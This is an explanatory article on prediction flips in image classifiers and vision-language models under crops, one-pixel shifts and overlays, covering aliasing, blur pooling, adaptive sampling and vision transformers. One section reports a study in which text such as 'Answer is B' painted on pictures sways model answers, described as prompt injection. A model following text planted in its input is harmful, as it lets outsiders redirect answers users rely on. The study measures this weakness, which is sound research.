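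Funke and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which researchers cropped pictures or reduced their resolution step by step until most people no longer recognised the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points. For machine vision algorithms, the drop on the same crops was only 14 points, so people seemed more sensitive to the changes. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network choosing the crops, the probability the network assigned to the correct class fell by 99 points.

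If a search for crops stops when a particular person or network fails, that person or network will look fragile. To compare rates fairly, the tester should draw the pairs at random before any model or person has answered.

People can also check the image pairs before testing a model on them. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) tested classifiers on neighbouring video frames, between which an object may turn away or leave the picture. Four annotators checked whether each pair had the correct label and looked similar, and accepted 81% of the pairs. In the other 19%, a wrong label or a real change in the image could have been mistaken for a model error.

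### Other models, second labels and near-ties

Running several models on the same pairs of images helps show whether the images or the model caused a flip. If every model flips on a pair, the tester should look at the images again, since the change may have hidden something. If only one model flips, the images are a less likely cause.

Disagreement between models is stronger evidence than agreement, because networks trained on the same photographs can share a weakness. Azulay and Weiss tested two versions of ResNet-50 that came pretrained with different software packages. When the crop moved by one pixel, one version changed its prediction on 6.1% of pairs and the other on 14%. The two have the same design and were tested on pictures from the same collection, so the pictures can't explain the difference.

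Some pictures have more than one correct label. A network might correctly label a photograph of a laptop on a desk "laptop" before a shift and "desk" after it. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that when a fragile crop covered a large part of the picture, it tended to contain several objects. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five, so many swaps of this kind didn't count as errors. A stricter test would have annotators list every acceptable label and set aside the flips between two of them. These flips are still inconsistent and might annoy someone who sorts photographs by label, but they aren't errors about the content.

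A near-tie between "wolf" and "husky" is reasonable if people are also split between the two labels. If everyone says "husky", the near-tie is part of the model's failure, and discarding the flip would understate that failure. Comparing the margin between the model's top two scores with how far people agree is therefore better than throwing out all near-ties.

### Text painted on the picture

Wani and colleagues ran controls that separate the different effects of adding text to a picture. They drew a box on each picture and wrote a short phrase in it, such as "Answer is B". The box covers part of the scene, the letters add sharp edges, and the words have a meaning, so a change in the model's answer could come from any of the three.

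They therefore made two further versions with a box of the same shape. One contained a random string of similar length and with a similar amount of ink, and the other contained nothing. The flip rates for two of the VLMs they tested were:

| Overlay | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Box with random text | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Box with answer-like text | 19.2% | 20.3% |

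For Qwen3-VL-2B, the empty box accounts for 4.3 percentage points. Random text adds 2.1 points, which is the effect of the extra edges. Replacing it with a readable answer adds another 12.8 points. Both texts cover about the same area and use about the same amount of ink, so this last increase comes from the meaning of the words. Wani and colleagues regard this effect as a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction.

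The three overlays rank in the same order in Gemma-3-4B, but the proportions differ. Meaning accounts for two thirds of the 19.2% in Qwen3-VL-2B and about two fifths of the 20.3% in Gemma-3-4B. The claim that answer-like text flips answers mainly through its meaning therefore holds better for Qwen3-VL-2B than for Gemma-3-4B.

The choice of letters also affects the flip rate. Wani and colleagues always named an option other than the model's original answer. With four options, a letter picked at random would match that answer a quarter of the time. If matching text never caused a flip, the rate for Qwen3-VL-2B would be about 14% instead of 19.2%, which is still more than twice the rate for random text.

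This design also explains why the answer-like text corrected more answers (881) than it spoiled (685). The overlay could name the correct option only if the model had started with a wrong answer. The text corrected 22% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 10.7% of the initially right ones.

Wani and colleagues point out that a model that always followed the overlays would have corrected 33% of its wrong answers, because only one of the three overlays named the correct option. They conclude that the model resists most overlays. But if all the corrections came from overlays that named the correct option, the model followed about two thirds of those overlays. In that case, it resisted overlays well when its original answer was right, but much less well when that answer was wrong and the overlay named the correct option.

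Only part of the 19.2% can be attributed to the model. The box may have hidden the object the question was about, so some of the 4.3 points could be legitimate changes of answer. The 12.8 points are easier to attribute to the model, if the question is about the scene rather than everything visible in the picture. A person would presumably ignore the words "Answer is B" on a photograph of a kitchen, but the test did not include people.

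### Dividing up the flips

In an invented example that combines the checks, a model flips on 30 of 200 pairs, a flip rate of 15%. A panel of people answers the same questions, and its answer also changes on 9 of those 30 pairs. On another 6, the model switches between two labels that the panel accepts for both versions. That leaves 30 − 9 − 6 = 15 flips attributable to the model, or 7.5% of all pairs.

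A pair that is in both groups must be subtracted only once. If 4 of the pairs with two correct labels were also among the 9 on which the panel's answer changed, the checks would exclude only 11 flips and attribute 19 to the model.

Setting a flip aside doesn't prove that the image caused it. If the panel's answer also changed on 51 of the 170 pairs where the model didn't flip, that would be 30%, the same share as among the model's flips (9 of 30). The model's flips would then have no connection with the panel's, which would suggest that the changes to the images were too severe for a fair test. If the panel's answer changed on only 5 of the 170, the model's flips would be concentrated where the images had lost information.

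Another reason to check the pairs without a flip is that they can contain errors that counting flips doesn't reveal. For example, if a crop removes the cup and the panel changes its answer to "no", a model that still answers "yes" is wrong.

### Whose reading counts?

One can object that it makes no sense to ask whether the image or the model is responsible, because every flip depends on both. A prediction flips only when the image lies near a boundary between two answers, and the model determines where that boundary is.

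The objection is right about causes. But attribution asks whether the answer ought to have changed, which requires a standard, and the standard can be a stated reference reader. Let A(x) be the set of answers that this reader accepts for image x. A flip is then chargeable to the model if

A(x) = A(x′), and at least one of ŷ(x) and ŷ(x′) is not in A(x).

In the example, the 9 flips fail the first condition because the panel's answer changed, and the 6 fail the second because both of the model's answers were acceptable. The other 15 meet both conditions. The image and the model still both contribute to every flip, but the definition classifies each one unambiguously.

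Whether a changed prediction is attributed to the image or the model depends on who reads the image, so a tester has to specify the reader. Someone who sees an image for a fifth of a second will miss details that the same person would find in a minute. A more patient reader can still interpret more heavily damaged images, so more of the changed predictions will be attributed to the model. Funke and colleagues note that viewing time has no direct equivalent for many algorithms, so no choice of viewing time is neutral. For X-rays, the obvious reader is a radiologist rather than a member of the public.

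People aren't always the strictest standard for comparison either. Shen and colleagues found that the three best networks were more accurate than people when Gaussian noise had destroyed more than about 85% of the visual information, by their measure. At that level, a human panel's answers may change even though the picture still contains enough information to answer correctly. Comparing the model with people would then lead us to attribute flips to the image, when comparing it with a more accurate reader would lead us to attribute them to the model.

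## Why can a one-pixel shift change a convolutional network's answer?

Moving a photograph by one pixel hardly changes its content, so if the answer changes, the cause is probably the network's own processing. In convolutional networks, the main cause is that some layers skip most of the positions where they could compute an output, so a shift changes which details fall on the remaining positions.

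### Convolution, pooling and stride

A convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of neighbouring values at each position, using the same weights everywhere. For example, a simple filter can subtract the value of the pixel to the left from each pixel's value. Applied to the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, it outputs 1 at position 2 (counting from 0), where the row turns from dark to bright, and 0 everywhere else. If the row shifts one place to the right and becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the 1 in the output moves to position 3.

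The network then usually adds a constant, called the bias, to each response and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). Both steps work the same way at every position, so the responses still shift with the picture.

Pooling merges neighbouring responses into one, either by keeping the largest (max pooling) or by taking the mean (average pooling). Convolution and pooling layers both have a stride, which is the step from one output position to the next. A layer with a stride of two keeps every second row and every second column, which is a quarter of the positions. Later layers then have less to compute, and each of their filters covers a larger part of the picture.

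Many networks average each of their final maps. If every layer had a stride of one, those averages would not depend on an object's position, apart from effects at the picture's edges. According to Azulay and Weiss, Kunihiko Fukushima wrote in the 1980s that shifting a pattern would not affect the final layer of his neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks. Many researchers later assumed the same of networks with several strided layers.

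### A thousand photographs, moved by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested this assumption in a study released in 2018 and revised in 2019. They used six pretrained networks, three from Keras and three from PyTorch. Besides shifting a crop or a small picture in a black frame, they tried two more one-pixel changes on their 1,000 photographs. In one, they filled the frame with colours averaged from nearby pixels, which avoids a hard black border. In the other, they left the small picture in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

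Flips occurred with all four methods. For the crop and the black frame, the flip rates were:

| Network | Package | Crop | Black frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |

With 1,000 photographs, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for a rate of 6% and 1.3 points for a rate of 20%. The differences among the three PyTorch networks are therefore too small to mean much, but the gap between the crop and the black frame is far too large to be due to chance.

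These networks never trained on small pictures in black frames, so the higher rates may only reflect how unfamiliar the test pictures were. Azulay and Weiss reply with their distinction between full and partial invariance. If the architecture made the network ignore position, shifting any picture would leave the answer unchanged, even if the picture had a black frame. A network with only partial invariance could still change its answer on unfamiliar pictures.

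The black frame is a fair test of the architecture, which fails it, but a poor guide to how often predictions on ordinary photographs flip. The crop test is a better guide because it uses the same kind of crops as training. Its flip rates still range from 5% to 14%.

### How a stride loses a feature

The failure is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a filter responds to an edge with a 1 at position 2, and the next step, with a stride of two, keeps only the even positions. The table shows how sampling changes this response and a copy shifted by one pixel, first without a blur and then with one. The blur replaces each value with 0.5 times itself plus 0.25 times each neighbour.

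| Step | Edge at position 2 | Sum | Edge at position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses at positions 0 to 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Even positions only | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Responses after the blur | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1 |
| Blurred, even positions only | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Subtract 0.3, set negatives to zero | 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

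Without the blur, the edge disappears completely when it falls on an odd position. With the blur, both sums are 0.5.

A little algebra shows why. Let S be the sum of all the responses and A the alternating sum r(0) − r(1) + r(2) − r(3) and so on. Then

sum over even positions = (S + A) ÷ 2

A one-pixel shift leaves S unchanged but reverses the sign of A, so the sum over even positions becomes (S − A) ÷ 2. In the example, S and A are both 1, so the sum is 1 before the shift and 0 after it. Chaman and Dokmanić derive the same relation with Fourier transforms.

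A measures how strongly the responses contain the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, the finest detail a row of positions can hold. At the even positions alone, this pattern reads +1, +1, +1, the same as a uniform area. This change of fine detail into false coarse detail is called aliasing. The blur removes the pattern entirely, since 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so A becomes zero and the shift no longer changes the sum.

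The sampling theorem gives the general condition. One can reconstruct a signal exactly from evenly spaced samples if the sampling frequency is more than twice the highest frequency in the signal. For a stride of two, every repeating pattern in the responses must then take more than four positions to repeat. Azulay and Weiss call responses that can be reconstructed in this way "shiftable", and they prove that the sum of their samples doesn't depend on the shift. If xᵢ are the sampled positions and B is a fixed interpolation function, then

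r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)

Adding this up over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is the sum of B over all positions and is the same for every sample. A shift doesn't change the left side, so it can't change the sum of the samples either.

The three-number blur in the table does not meet the theorem's condition, because it removes the finest pattern but only weakens slightly coarser ones. It is still enough to equalise the sums after a single stride of two.

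### Why blurring is not enough

In the last row of the table, the sums differ again. The blurred edge leaves either one sample of 0.5 or two samples of 0.25, and only the 0.5 is still positive after subtracting 0.3. Another blur at this point wouldn't help, because blurring preserves sums and the sums are already 0.2 and 0.

A perfect blur, which removes every frequency above the limit, has the same problem. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, the samples of the original are a single 1 surrounded by zeros, while those of the shifted copy include two values of about 0.64 with smaller positive and negative values around them. Both sets add up to 1, but if the network subtracts 0.7 from each sample and applies ReLU, the original's samples add up to 0.3 and the copy's add up to 0.

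ReLU causes this discrepancy because it cuts responses off sharply, which creates new fine detail after the blur has removed the old. Some other nonlinear operations don't cause it. For example, it follows from a result of Chaman and Dokmanić that squaring ideally blurred responses would leave the two sums equal. With ReLU, the size of the discrepancy depends on the network's learned weights and biases, so including a blur in the design can't guarantee invariance.

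The strides of successive layers also multiply, so by its last layers InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, samples its input only at every 60th position. Its output is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only when the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one in 3,600 shifts. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, confirmed the pattern in a VGG network. After the first pooling layer, the responses moved correctly with the image only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further pooling layer doubled that number.

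Most one-pixel shifts don't change the network's answer. Losing an edge changes only some of the responses that are averaged to compute each score, and the combined effect is usually smaller than the gap between the top two scores.

### Removing the stride

To find where in a network the instability arises, Azulay and Weiss trained new classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers in three pretrained networks. When they shifted the crop by one pixel, classifiers on early layers changed their answers on fewer than 5% of the pictures, and the rate rose with depth. This is consistent with the explanation that the effect of strides accumulates across layers, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because deeper classifiers also use different features. Isolating it would require measuring the aliasing in each layer.

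Removing the strides is a more direct test. Azulay and Weiss trained two similar networks, one with subsampling and one without, on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. Both were about 80% accurate. The network without subsampling never flipped its answer under a one-pixel shift, even on pictures shrunk to sizes absent from its training data and placed in a black frame. I find this their most convincing experiment because changing only the architecture eliminated the flips.

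According to Zhang, removing the strides from a VGG network increases the computation in its second block of layers by a factor of 4, rising to a factor of 256 in its fifth.

Besides strides, fully connected layers can also make the answer depend on position. VGG16 passes its final feature maps to these layers without averaging them, and the layers have a separate weight for every position. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, added averaging to VGG16 and tested it on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The average relative loss in performance fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining loss followed a periodic pattern. They attribute this to the pooling layers, whose windows line up again whenever the shift is a multiple of their size.

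Fully connected layers can't be the general explanation for one-pixel flips. ResNet-50 averages its final feature maps, yet in PyTorch its predictions flipped as often as VGG16's on shifted crops. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues regard these layers as the root cause of the sensitivity, which may be right for VGG16 under large shifts.

### Why training on shifted crops doesn't cure it

ImageNet classifiers usually train on random crops, so a network is as likely to receive one crop as the same crop moved by a pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that if the architecture doesn't make the network ignore such shifts, this training may teach it to ignore them only in the training pictures, because training rewards correct answers only on those pictures.

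The training pictures also vary little in framing. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" class by hand and found that almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the photograph inside the frame. When the photograph was close to 220 pixels, nearly the full input size, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of the answers. At close to 100 pixels, it altered about 30% in the more modern networks.

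The other test used only ordinary crops, so the objection about strange frames doesn't apply. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each picture was by averaging the similarity between its ResNet-50 representation and the ten closest in the training set. The flip rate was close to zero for the most typical pictures and approached 30% for the least typical, with similar curves for three different networks.

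But typical pictures probably also have larger margins, so any disturbance would change the network's answer less often. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in a picture predicts how sensitive other networks are to shifting it, though apparently less well than similarity does. The experiment therefore shows that answers change more often for unusual pictures, but not how much of this is due to poorly learned invariance and how much to small margins.

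Azulay and Weiss trained versions of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with no shifted pictures, with shrunken pictures moved around a black background, or with enlarged and cropped pictures. The more varied training reduced flips, but mainly for the range of picture sizes it covered.

### Blurring before sampling

Zhang developed the first widely used fix after noticing that max pooling with a stride of two takes the maximum at every position and then discards every second result. Only the discarding breaks equivariance, so he placed a blur between the two steps.

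Zhang's example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, treated as a loop. Taking the maximum of each value and its right neighbour gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping every second value then gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the blur from the earlier table is applied before sampling, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer to each other and have equal sums. For a convolution with a stride of two, Zhang computes the output at every position, applies ReLU, blurs and then samples.

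He measured consistency as the chance that two random shifts of a picture get the same label, which is a harsher test than a single pixel. The best results on ImageNet with his five-number blur were modest:

| Network | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
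| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |

The blur removed about a fifth of ResNet-50's flips. Doubling the number of layers helped less, raising consistency by only 0.6 points. The blur also improved accuracy, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information. On ImageNet-P, it made ResNet-50 more stable under nine of the ten kinds of change, all except brightness.

The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10. A seven-number blur raised the consistency of a VGG network trained without shifted pictures from 88.1% to 98.1%. When training included shifted pictures, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, and accuracy fell slightly. This blur added about 12% to the running time.

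Zhang also let training adjust the blur instead of keeping it fixed. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-number blur. He points out that nothing in the training objective rewards shift invariance, which is consistent with Azulay and Weiss's argument about random crops.

When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks, shifting the image by one pixel within the black frame still flipped about 15% of the answers, and 20% on the least typical crops. They attribute the remaining flips to ReLU, but other causes are possible. To save computation, Zhang left the first strided convolution in ResNet-50 without a blur. That omission can't explain all the flips, because VGG16 has no strided convolutions, and its consistency rose by only 1.7 points even though he blurred all five of its pooling layers. VGG16's fully connected layers and the differences at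 the edges of shifted crops may also contribute.

### Choosing the grid from the picture

Chaman and Dokmanić removed the edge differences by using cyclic shifts and making the convolutions wrap around as well. They also used networks that average their final maps. In this setup, adding a five-number blur to ResNet-18 raised its consistency on ImageNet from 80.4% to 87.9%, but its answer still changed on about 12% of the pictures. This is better evidence that blurring itself doesn't fully fix the problem.

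A stride of two can keep either the even or the odd positions along each dimension, so in two dimensions there are four possible grids. Chaman and Dokmanić's repair, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the grid with the largest norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. A one-pixel shift moves the values from one grid to another without altering them, so selecting a grid by its values picks the same values before and after the shift.

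In the edge example, the even positions hold 0, 1, 0 and the odd positions hold 0, 0, 0, so the rule selects the even grid. After the shift, the 1 is on the odd grid, so the rule selects the odd grid and the sum is still 1. Applying ReLU afterwards doesn't reintroduce the inconsistency, because it receives the same values, possibly in new positions.

For ResNet-18, trained without shifted pictures, the consistency figures were:

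| Sampling | ImageNet, cyclic shifts | CIFAR-10, cyclic shifts | CIFAR-10, shifted crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 80.4% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Five-number blur | 87.9% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive grid | 100% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive grid and blur | 99.98% | 100% | 96.3% |

The missing 0.02% in consistency on ImageNet comes from 10 of the 50,000 pictures, in which two grids had the same norm, so the rule did not determine which one to use. The networks were also fully consistent before any training, even though their predicted labels were useless at that point.

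With shifted crops and ordinary padding, the adaptive grid's guarantee no longer held, and it did no better than the five-number blur in this network. Shifting a crop brings new pixels in at its edge, and each convolution spreads the difference further into the image. Cameras don't produce cyclic shifts, but the claim in the paper's title, "truly shift-invariant", holds only for shifts of that kind.

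The adaptive grid has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar pictures. Chaman and Dokmanić flipped CIFAR-10 pictures top to bottom and tested whether cyclic shifts changed the networks' labels. The network with the adaptive grid never changed its label. Flipping the pictures lowered consistency from 98.2% to 89.2% in the network with the blur, and from 97.8% to 84.9% in an ordinary network trained on shifted pictures.

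Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, but again the training didn't include shifted pictures. When training on CIFAR-10 did include them, ordinary networks were about as accurate as those that combined the adaptive grid with a blur. Computing the norms also increased ResNet-18's running time from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds per picture.

Later methods apply the same idea with different rules. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the largest-norm rule with a choice that the network learns from data. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) instead summarise the responses relative to a reference point that moves with the picture. They report 100% consistency on three collections of small pictures, and their proof likewise assumes cyclic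 shifts.

Shifts by a fraction of a pixel are harder for adaptive grids. For a half-pixel shift, software has to compute new pixel values instead of just moving the existing ones from one grid to another. When Michaeli and Soudry put adaptive grids into a small vision transformer, its consistency was 100% for whole-pixel shifts but 87.5% for half-pixel shifts, compared with 82.0% for the unmodified network.

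## Do larger models and redesigned networks still change their answers?

One of the two main hopes for getting rid of these flips is that a network will learn to ignore small shifts, whatever its design, if it trains on enough varied pictures. In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) tested how well networks trained on pictures in the centre of a frame could classify pictures elsewhere in it, and argued that with extremely large datasets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself".

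The other hope is that a network's design can guarantee invariance, even for pictures unlike any in its training set. For example, Azulay and Weiss describe a classifier that uses only a picture's power spectrum, which records how strong each frequency is but not where the pattern lies. A cyclic shift leaves the power spectrum unchanged, so it can't change the classifier's answer.

Shifman and Weiss tested both hopes in 2024, using networks that were then among the best available.

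### The patch grid

Vision transformers usually begin with a much larger stride than convolutional networks. Michaeli and Soudry point out that cutting a picture into 16 by 16 patches and multiplying each by the same matrix is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. When the picture shifts, the grid stays fixed to the frame, so the contents of every patch change.

A row of eight pixels, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, splits into two patches of four, (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose one number in each patch's token is the sum of the patch's right half minus the sum of its left half. This number is 1 for the first patch and 0 for the second. If the row moves one place to the right, the patches become (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the number is 0 for both. The edge now lies between the two patches, so this number no longer detects it.

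A later layer can still find the edge by comparing the two tokens. A 16 by 16 patch in three colours contains 768 values, and a token with 768 numbers can preserve them all. The later layers then receive almost the same information in a different form, and they have to learn that both forms mean the same thing. Learning invariance from data is therefore more plausible than it would be if the grid discarded the detail.

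There are many forms to learn, though. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a row of pixels cut into patches of length L can produce L different sets of tokens, depending on where the grid starts. A picture cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels can produce 256 sets. Even a shift by exactly one patch changes the input to the later layers, because each patch keeps its content but gets the position code of its new place.

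Ding and colleagues list attention over the whole picture and layer normalisation, which rescales each token, as shift-equivariant. Michaeli and Soudry say that both break equivariance in their standard form. The claims are compatible because Ding and colleagues consider shifts by whole tokens, while Michaeli and Soudry also consider shifts by a fraction of a token, such as a one-pixel shift, which is a sixteenth of a token.

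When Shifman and Weiss slid a crop across pictures of a black widow spider, a water bottle and a Yorkshire terrier, DINOv2's probability for the correct label rose and fell repeatedly. They attribute this to the model's grid of non-overlapping patches. Checking whether the oscillation repeats once per patch width would test that explanation.

### Cyclic and realistic shifts

When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and new content enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss call this a realistic shift and imitate it by moving the crop window. In a cyclic shift, nothing enters or leaves the picture.

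Rojas-Gomez and colleagues extend the idea behind Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive grid to transformers. They let the image's content determine where the patch grid starts, and do the same in the later steps that group or merge tokens. They report 100% consistency under cyclic shifts for four types of vision transformer. As in convolutional networks, the guarantee depends on the shift being cyclic and no longer holds when new pixels enter at the border.

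No useful classifier could offer the same guarantee for realistic shifts. If a crop window slides one pixel at a time across a panorama, from a dog at one end to a cat at the other, a classifier that labels both animals correctly must change its label at some step. At most, we can ask that flips be rare and happen only where the content is ambiguous.

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, went further than earlier designs by proving invariance to cyclic shifts of a fraction of a pixel as well. Their alias-free convolutional network (AFC) replaces ReLU with polynomials, such as squaring. Squaring a wave gives

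cos²(ωx) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωx),

so the highest frequency exactly doubles. If the network doubles the number of samples before squaring, the new detail still fits between them, and a filter can remove it before the network returns to the original spacing. ReLU has a sharp corner that creates detail at arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite number of extra samples is enough.

### Seven networks and one pixel

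Shifman and Weiss used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the labelled object stays in view in every crop. Besides ResNet-50, DINOv2 and AFC, they tested OpenCLIP, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT), and small and large versions of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-text pairs, and the ViT and both ConvNeXts on ImageNet alone. The table shows accuracy and how often the label or the nearest neighbour stayed the same after a realistic one-pixel shift.

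| Network | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Neighbour, random shift | Neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.3% | not given | not given | 71.0% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
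| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

The results give some support to the hope that scale makes predictions more consistent. DINOv2, also a vision transformer, kept the same neighbour far more often than the ViT trained on ImageNet. It was trained on a larger dataset but also with a different method, so the dataset may not explain the whole difference. Among the convolutional networks, the large ConvNeXt changed its answer under random shifts about half as often as the small one (2.1% against 3.9%).

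A huge dataset was neither necessary nor sufficient for stable predictions. The large ConvNeXt did at least as well as DINOv2 on all four measures of stability, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. OpenCLIP kept its label no more often than ResNet-50. This comparison is slightly unfair to OpenCLIP, because its accuracy figure, and probably its labels in the shift test, come from a vote among the most similar labelled pictures rather than from a trained classifier.

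AFC supports the hope that redesigning a network helps, since it was the most stable network by every measure. It is a modified version of the small ConvNeXt, so the cleanest comparison is between these two. The redesign reduced label flips under random shifts from 3.9% to about 1%, and worst-case neighbour changes from 40.8% to 10.2%. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in this test. Shifman and Weiss measured AFC's accuracy at 74.9%, but they also quote 82.1% from the original AFC paper. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so it is unclear how much accuracy the redesign loses.

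Shifman and Weiss state in their abstract that a realistic one-pixel shift can fool a model 11% of the time even if the model was built to withstand cyclic shifts. This is roughly AFC's rate of worst-case neighbour changes, but AFC's label changed in only 2.7% of worst-case tests.

Longer shifts caused more changes in every network. With shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2 kept the same label in 84.2% of worst-case tests and the same neighbour in 26.9%. AFC kept the same label in 87.7% and the same neighbour in 55.0%.

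### Is a changed neighbour a fault?

The label and neighbour results differ so much partly because the neighbour test responds to much smaller movements of the representation. A representation can move far within the region that the classifier labels "golf ball", but the candidate neighbours all show golf balls, so even a short move can change which one is closest.

Shifman and Weiss illustrate this with a picture of a baby holding a lens cap. They took 1,024 crops of it and found DINOv2's nearest neighbour for each. The nearest neighbour switched among four pictures, all of which resembled the original. They conclude that the representation is meaningful but not robust.

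I don't think these changes should count as errors, because there is no correct answer to which of several similar pictures is the most similar. A person choosing among 1,300 lens caps might also change their mind. In an image search engine, though, the change is a fault, because searching with two copies of a photograph that look identical would return different results.

The test result means little as a measure of quality without the network's accuracy, because a network that gave every picture the same representation would pass perfectly if ties always went to the same candidate. The result also depends on the collection of pictures. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, DINOv2 kept its neighbour in 74.9% of worst-case tests, more often than on ImageNet, although its accuracy was only 49.0%. Recording how far the old neighbour falls in the ranking would be more informative,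 because a drop to second place is much less serious than a drop to 200th.

### Choosing the crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that requires no retraining. Their program scores every possible crop of a picture, selects the highest-scoring crop that also scores higher than its eight neighbours, and passes only that crop to the network. The score depends only on the pixels inside the crop. If the picture shifts by one pixel and the selected crop is still fully in view, the program usually selects it again, and the network receives exactly the same input.

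The score can be computed without finding the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the results and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which has positive weights in the centre and negative weights around them, and responds to large blobs.

Shifman and Weiss derive a lower bound on how often the answer survives the worst shift. Let the picture be n by n pixels and the crop k by k. Along each side, the crop can then start at

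m = n − k + 1

positions. An adversary may shift the picture by up to Δ pixels in any direction. Along one side, all the shifted versions together contain m + 2Δ different crop positions, and m − 2Δ of these are present in every version. If the highest-scoring crop of all is among those, every version selects it. Assuming that the highest score is equally likely to be at any position, the probability of this is

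((m − 2Δ) ÷ (m + 2Δ))²,

with the square because the condition must hold both horizontally and vertically.

Shifman and Weiss give the example of a 256 by 256 picture and a 150 by 150 crop, for which m = 107 and the bound is (105/109)², or about 93%. Their results table lists a bound of 91.02% for one-pixel shifts because the experiments used 224 by 224 pictures and 140 by 140 crops, which give m = 85 and a bound of (83/87)².

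The bound applies to the random score only to the extent that its maximum is spread evenly. It doesn't strictly apply to the Mexican hat, which favours places where the picture contains a blob. In practice both versions did better than the bound, because a network often gives the same answer when the selected crop changes. Across four networks, the nearest neighbour stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift in 93% to 95% of cases. DINOv2's label stayed the same in about 98.7%.

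The cost in accuracy depended heavily on the network:

| Network | Accuracy before | With random score | With Mexican hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 78.1% | 78.9% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 73.3% | 72.9% |

The abstract mentions a drop of only 1%, which is close to the result for DINOv2 (1.5 to 1.7 points), but both ConvNeXts lost around five points. A crop of 140 by 140 contains 39% of the picture's area, so some loss is expected.

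Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method instead selects a 224 by 224 crop from a 256 by 256 picture, as ordinary preprocessing does. But m would then be 33, and the bound would fall to (31/35)², or 78%, which is lower than the rate at which DINOv2 keeps its label without any remedy.

For cyclic shifts, the program can also include crops that wrap around the edges. The set of crops is then the same after every whole-pixel shift, so consistency is 100%. DINOv2's accuracy is almost unchanged at 83.9%.

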